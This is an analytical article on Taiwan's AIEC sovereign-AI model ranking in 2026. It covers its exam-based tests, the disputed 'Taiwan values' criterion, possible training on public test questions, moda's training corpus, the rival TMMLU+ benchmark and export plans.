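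The two reasons can conflict. A Taiwanese bank that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Taipei keeps its data under Taiwanese law, but the model's outlook still comes from its training in China. Running a Taiwanese model on a rented server abroad would avoid that problem but expose the bank's data to foreign law. AIEC's ranking covers only language, knowledge and outlook, not which country's law applies to the data.

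Others share Lin's worry about outlook. The 監察院 wrote in 2025 that sovereign AI affects the survival of the nation's culture and values. 蕭新晟, whose company builds customer-service chatbots for finance, warned in December 2026 that AI full of content from elsewhere could damage local culture more than Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (台灣大紀元, 2026, *AI文化衝擊或超越抖音*).

There is less agreement on how much Taiwan has to build on its own. According to *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (蘇, 2026), Dai Hao-jun of Shih Hsin University argues that no country needs to make everything from chips to models, and that Taiwan should first work out its strengths and weaknesses. *從國際 AI 發展趨勢探析我國主權 AI 推展策略* (林, 2025), a personal paper by a government official, lists the weaknesses as dependence on others for computing power, too little data and the loss of talent abroad. On Dai's view, a ranking that includes foreign models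 is useful because Taiwan will keep using many of them.

### The results from May to November

According to Hon Hai, these evaluations began in March 2025. AIEC published a set of results on 6 May 2026. Wang reported APMIC's announcement that its model ACE-1 had ranked in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values.

On 29 July Lin said that AIEC had tested 163 models, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). Five weeks later the total was 188, from the United States, Europe, China, Taiwan and elsewhere. (This doesn't mean that AIEC had passed its 2026 target of 145 open-weight models, because the 188 include commercial ones.)

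| Date in 2026 | Models tested | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Not reported | ACE-1 in the top five, and first on Taiwan values |
| 29 July | 163 | None reported |
| 2 September | 188 | GPT-5.6-Sol first, Claude-Fable-5 second, Gemini-2.5-Pro third, Yating's model fourth |
| 27 November | Not reported | FoxBrain v2.1 second, according to its developer |

The top three models in September came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth and that models from APMIC and Hon Hai's research institute also made the top 20. moda's written announcement gives no scores. It also leaves out how the Chinese models did, although none was in the top four. That omission is strange because the influence of Chinese training data is one of the main reasons for the ranking.

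Lin was most pleased with Yating, whose model has 30 billion parameters. He put each of the top three at more than a trillion, which is presumably an estimate, since their developers don't usually publish sizes. But the gap is certainly large, and Lin is right that a small model uses less electricity and doesn't necessarily need a big computing centre.

Google's third place is harder to interpret because Gemini-2.5-Pro dates from 2025 and Google had released newer models by September 2026. Either AIEC had not tested the newer models or they did worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

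Hon Hai reported a later result on 27 November. Its new 31-billion-parameter model, FoxBrain v2.1, came second in the results compiled so far, according to 三立新聞網's *鴻海研究院FoxBrain 台灣主權AI評測居全球第2*. It scored 96.20% on the language test, 91.37% on the society test and 98.00% on Taiwan values. These are the most detailed scores that any developer or moda has announced, but they come from the company and cover only its own model.

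### The three tests

The language test uses questions from the Chinese paper of the GSAT entrance exam, and the society and culture test uses the GSAT's social studies questions. Both draw on the last five years of papers. For Taiwan values, AIEC asks about democratic institutions and social views on which Taiwanese society has "a certain consensus", in moda's words as reprinted by 邱.

moda's announcement does not give the number of questions, the scoring rules or the weight of each test in the overall rank. Hon Hai describes its three figures as rates of correct answers, which allows a rough calculation. If each figure is a simple share of questions answered correctly in one run, the language test must have had at least 79 questions (76 right out of 79 is 96.20%), the society test at least 139 and the values test at least 50. The real numbers may well be higher. But if the values test does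 have only 50 questions, a single answer changes a model's score by two percentage points, which could be worth several places near the top.

The ranking also depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose, with invented scores, that one model gets 98, 90 and 94 on language, society and values, and another gets 92, 90 and 99. With equal weights, the first model ranks higher, by 94 to 93.7. If values count for half the total and the other tests for a quarter each, the second ranks higher, by 95 to 94. Without the weights, nobody outside AIEC can tell how much a high rank depends on knowledge of Taiwan and how much on agreement with the values questions.

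A Chinese exam is also a debatable test of Taiwanese language. 李 and 張 reviewed the 2026 paper with other Taipei teachers in *115 學年度學科能力測驗 國綜 試題分析報告*. Pupils had to match remarks by the ancient philosopher Han Fei to classical texts such as the Mencius, follow the history of soap through Ming and Qing literature, and compare writings by Zhuge Liang and Cao Cao. Pupils in mainland China also read much of this literature. A Chinese model could do well on the exam and still call a potato 土豆, the mistake that AIEC's 2024 vocabulary test was designed to catch.

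In AIEC's defence, the same paper included questions on the Taiwania tree, a contemporary Taiwanese writer and oral history, and required careful reading. The teachers noted more questions that required inference and thought the answer options separated strong candidates from weak ones. Exam setters are also independent of moda and the AI companies. A list of Taiwanese words would be a purer test of local usage but show much less about whether a model can read a difficult text.

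### Whether the models had seen the questions

Past GSAT papers are public, and teachers discuss them online question by question. The *taiwan exams* dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, contains Taiwanese exam questions, including biology ones, in machine-readable form. A model's training data may therefore include the GSAT questions, and a developer who wanted a better rank could easily train a model on old papers.

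This matters most for comparisons between Taiwanese and foreign models. A Taiwanese company has a reason to train on Taiwanese exams, while OpenAI probably gives them little thought. So when a model with 31 billion parameters beats nearly every larger one, the cause could be good local training data or training on the test questions. Hon Hai credits its data handling and training methods, and there is no evidence that it trained FoxBrain on the questions.

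Gemini-2.5-Pro's third place is some evidence that memorising doesn't fully explain the ranking. Google released the model before pupils sat the 2026 exam in January of that year, so its training can't have included that paper. But its training could have included the four earlier papers, assuming that AIEC used those from 2022 to 2026.

AIEC could settle much of this by publishing scores for each year's exam paper. If a model scored much lower on papers written after its training ended, that would suggest it had memorized earlier ones, just as a gap between scores on the public and confidential questions would in AIEC's product tests. Testing models right after each January's exam, before the questions spread online, would be better still.

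FoxBrain scored 96% on language and 98% on values, so AIEC may soon need harder questions, although it had only recently moved up from the junior high school exam.

### The dispute over Taiwan values

According to 吳, Lin explained that the values questions cover issues on which Taiwan's government and opposition agree with each other but not with China. His example is the relationship between the media and the government. In Taiwan the media are a fourth estate that keeps watch on the government, while in China they speak for it. A model that gives China's answer loses the point.

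It isn't clear who decided that the parties agree. moda's announcement mentions no opinion poll, panel or consultation with the opposition, and the parties are not represented on AIEC's steering committee or technical review group, as the 數位產業署 defines them. The ministry, whose head is a cabinet member, therefore seems to have judged for itself what the opposition believes. It is probably right about press freedom but could be wrong about other questions, and the opposition can't easily object to any of them because AIEC has not published the list.

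The test rewards a political position, because a model scores higher by siding with liberal democracy against the Chinese government. Lin's best reply would be that the test cannot be neutral on this. A Taiwanese pupil who asks a chatbot what newspapers are for should get an answer that fits Taiwan, and a model that describes newspapers as the government's mouthpiece is wrong about Taiwan. Choosing points that Taiwan's parties share is also a sensible way to keep the governing party's programme out of the test.

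moda speaks of a model's understanding of Taiwan values, whereas Taiwan News described the criterion in July as alignment with them. A model could correctly answer a factual question such as "How do people in Taiwan see the role of the media?" without holding a view, but "What should the media do?" asks it to take a side. Without the questions, it is impossible to say whether AIEC measures understanding or alignment.

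Because AIEC chooses questions that distinguish Taiwan from China, it leaves out most of what distinguishes Taiwan from the United States or Japan, an effect Lin did not mention. An American model that has learned nothing specific about Taiwan will still answer that the press should hold the government to account. This may help explain why American models did so well, and it is hard to reconcile with Lin's argument that a model has the outlook of the country that trained it. The values test seems better at detecting a Chinese official outlook than at recognising a Taiwanese one.

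The ranking also leaves out issues on which Taiwan's parties disagree, such as how close relations with China should be. A model could get full marks and still favour one party on all of them. To test for that, AIEC would have to check whether a model presents both sides fairly, which is closer to the fairness criterion in its 2024 draft.

Most public comment on the ranking seems to have come from companies that did well in it, and there has been little open criticism of the values test from legislators or researchers. Hon Hai, one of those companies, cautioned that the results reflect this set of questions under these test conditions and do not represent a model's ability in all language, reasoning or industrial uses, according to 三立新聞網.

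### moda's training corpus

moda ranks the models and also supplies text to train them on. It launched the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus in December 2025, partly to relieve the shortage of Traditional Chinese data. The corpus grew from 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to 6.5 billion in about a year, with more than 8,000 datasets from over 200 government bodies, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

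The growth is impressive compared with the 58 public datasets that TAIDE once had to work with. But the environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of the 6.5 billion tokens, mostly research on subjects such as water quality and climate. This text may teach a model less about everyday Taiwan than smaller contributions such as a public television channel's transcripts of programmes in Taiwanese Hokkien. The corpus is also more useful for adapting an existing model than for training a large one from scratch, which usually takes trillions of tokens.

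By the end of August, 59 people and organisations had applied to use the sovereign AI training corpus, including the computer maker ASUS, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫* (2026). AIEC also applied. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government Supports AI Through Open Data* lists it among AI model developers, alongside TAIDE, the developer community Twinkle AI and Google, but does not explain why AIEC wanted the text. AIEC is not known to build models, so "developer" is probably loose wording.

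If AIEC wrote test questions from the corpus, developers who had trained on the same documents would have an advantage. APMIC, for example, trains its models on Taiwanese text and spoke about this at moda's event for the corpus in December. But nothing suggests that AIEC used the corpus to write questions for the ranking, since two of the tests come from exams and moda describes the third as questions about shared views. AIEC may want the corpus to check for overlap with its tests.

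Some overlap in subject matter between the corpus and the questions would be harmless. moda built the corpus to teach models about Taiwan, so a model that learns the history of Tainan from it and then answers a question about Tainan is working as intended. Overlap would be a problem only if the training text included the questions themselves or passages that give away the answers. AIEC could avoid this by keeping a set of documents out of the corpus and writing its questions from those.

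moda's several roles are a more lasting problem. The same ministry supplies the data, promotes Taiwanese models, runs the centre that ranks them and hopes to sell the results abroad. It has an interest in Taiwanese models doing well. The September results don't look rigged, with three American models at the top, but publishing the method would be a better reassurance than the order of the winners.

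### A private alternative, TMMLU+

iKala, a Taiwanese AI company, has its own test of knowledge in Traditional Chinese. The original TMMLU+ had 22,690 questions in 66 subjects, six times as many questions as its predecessor, and research teams at Google and Meta have used it, according to iKala (2026), in *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？*, a sponsored article. In September 2026 the company released version 1.1, for which it reviewed all 66 fields and updated questions on law, society and government policy that had gone out of date.

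TMMLU+ covers far more subjects than the GSAT. iKala publishes the questions, so any researcher can rerun the test and look for mistakes, but a developer can also train a model on them. AIEC's exam questions have the same weakness. Its values questions may be safer if they stay secret, but then outsiders can't check them.

iKala's chairman, 程世嘉, argues that Taiwan should have its own standards for judging models as well as models of its own, which is close to moda's position. He also warns that companies spend millions on trials, only to find that a model with high public scores does badly in their actual work. iKala is therefore moving towards testing whether AI agents can use tools and finish a job. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning applies to AIEC's ranking just as well. A model that reads Han Fei correctly may still make a mess of an insurance claim.

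### Specialised models and exports

moda's answer is to test models for particular professions. It named finance, law, education and medicine in September, and officials from the justice ministry, the education ministry and the Financial Supervisory Commission came to the announcement. The head of the ADI said that ministries would supply the rules and professional knowledge in their fields as a basis for the tests, as 邱 reported. This would fill a real gap, because a ministry knows what a correct answer about banking rules looks like and AIEC's staff may not. The guest list in moda's announcement included nobody from the health ministry, so medicine may be further behind.

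The developers at the event agreed that Taiwanese companies needn't compete with the large international models at everything and could specialise in areas where local knowledge matters. moda said that Taiwan's specialised models also did quite well on Taiwan values, but it gave no scores. A good result on values is little evidence that a legal model cites the right statute.

Lin hopes to sell this work abroad, though moda has not named a customer. In July he said that some countries wanted partners other than the United States and China, and that Taiwan could offer them computing infrastructure, cybersecurity and AI evaluation together, according to Taiwan News. In September moda added that Taiwanese software companies could turn their work into standard products and help other countries build sovereign models.

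A foreign buyer would have no use for GSAT questions, but it could buy the software and general method and add its own school exams and list of shared values. Substituting the exams is straightforward, but the values list is riskier because a government without a free opposition could call its own doctrine a consensus and mark models down for disagreeing. China's rules for generative AI already require services to uphold "core socialist values". AIEC's test is different because developers can ignore its ranking and its questions are meant to have the opposition's agreement. An exported version would need a way to establish such agreement, which moda has yet to explain for its own version.
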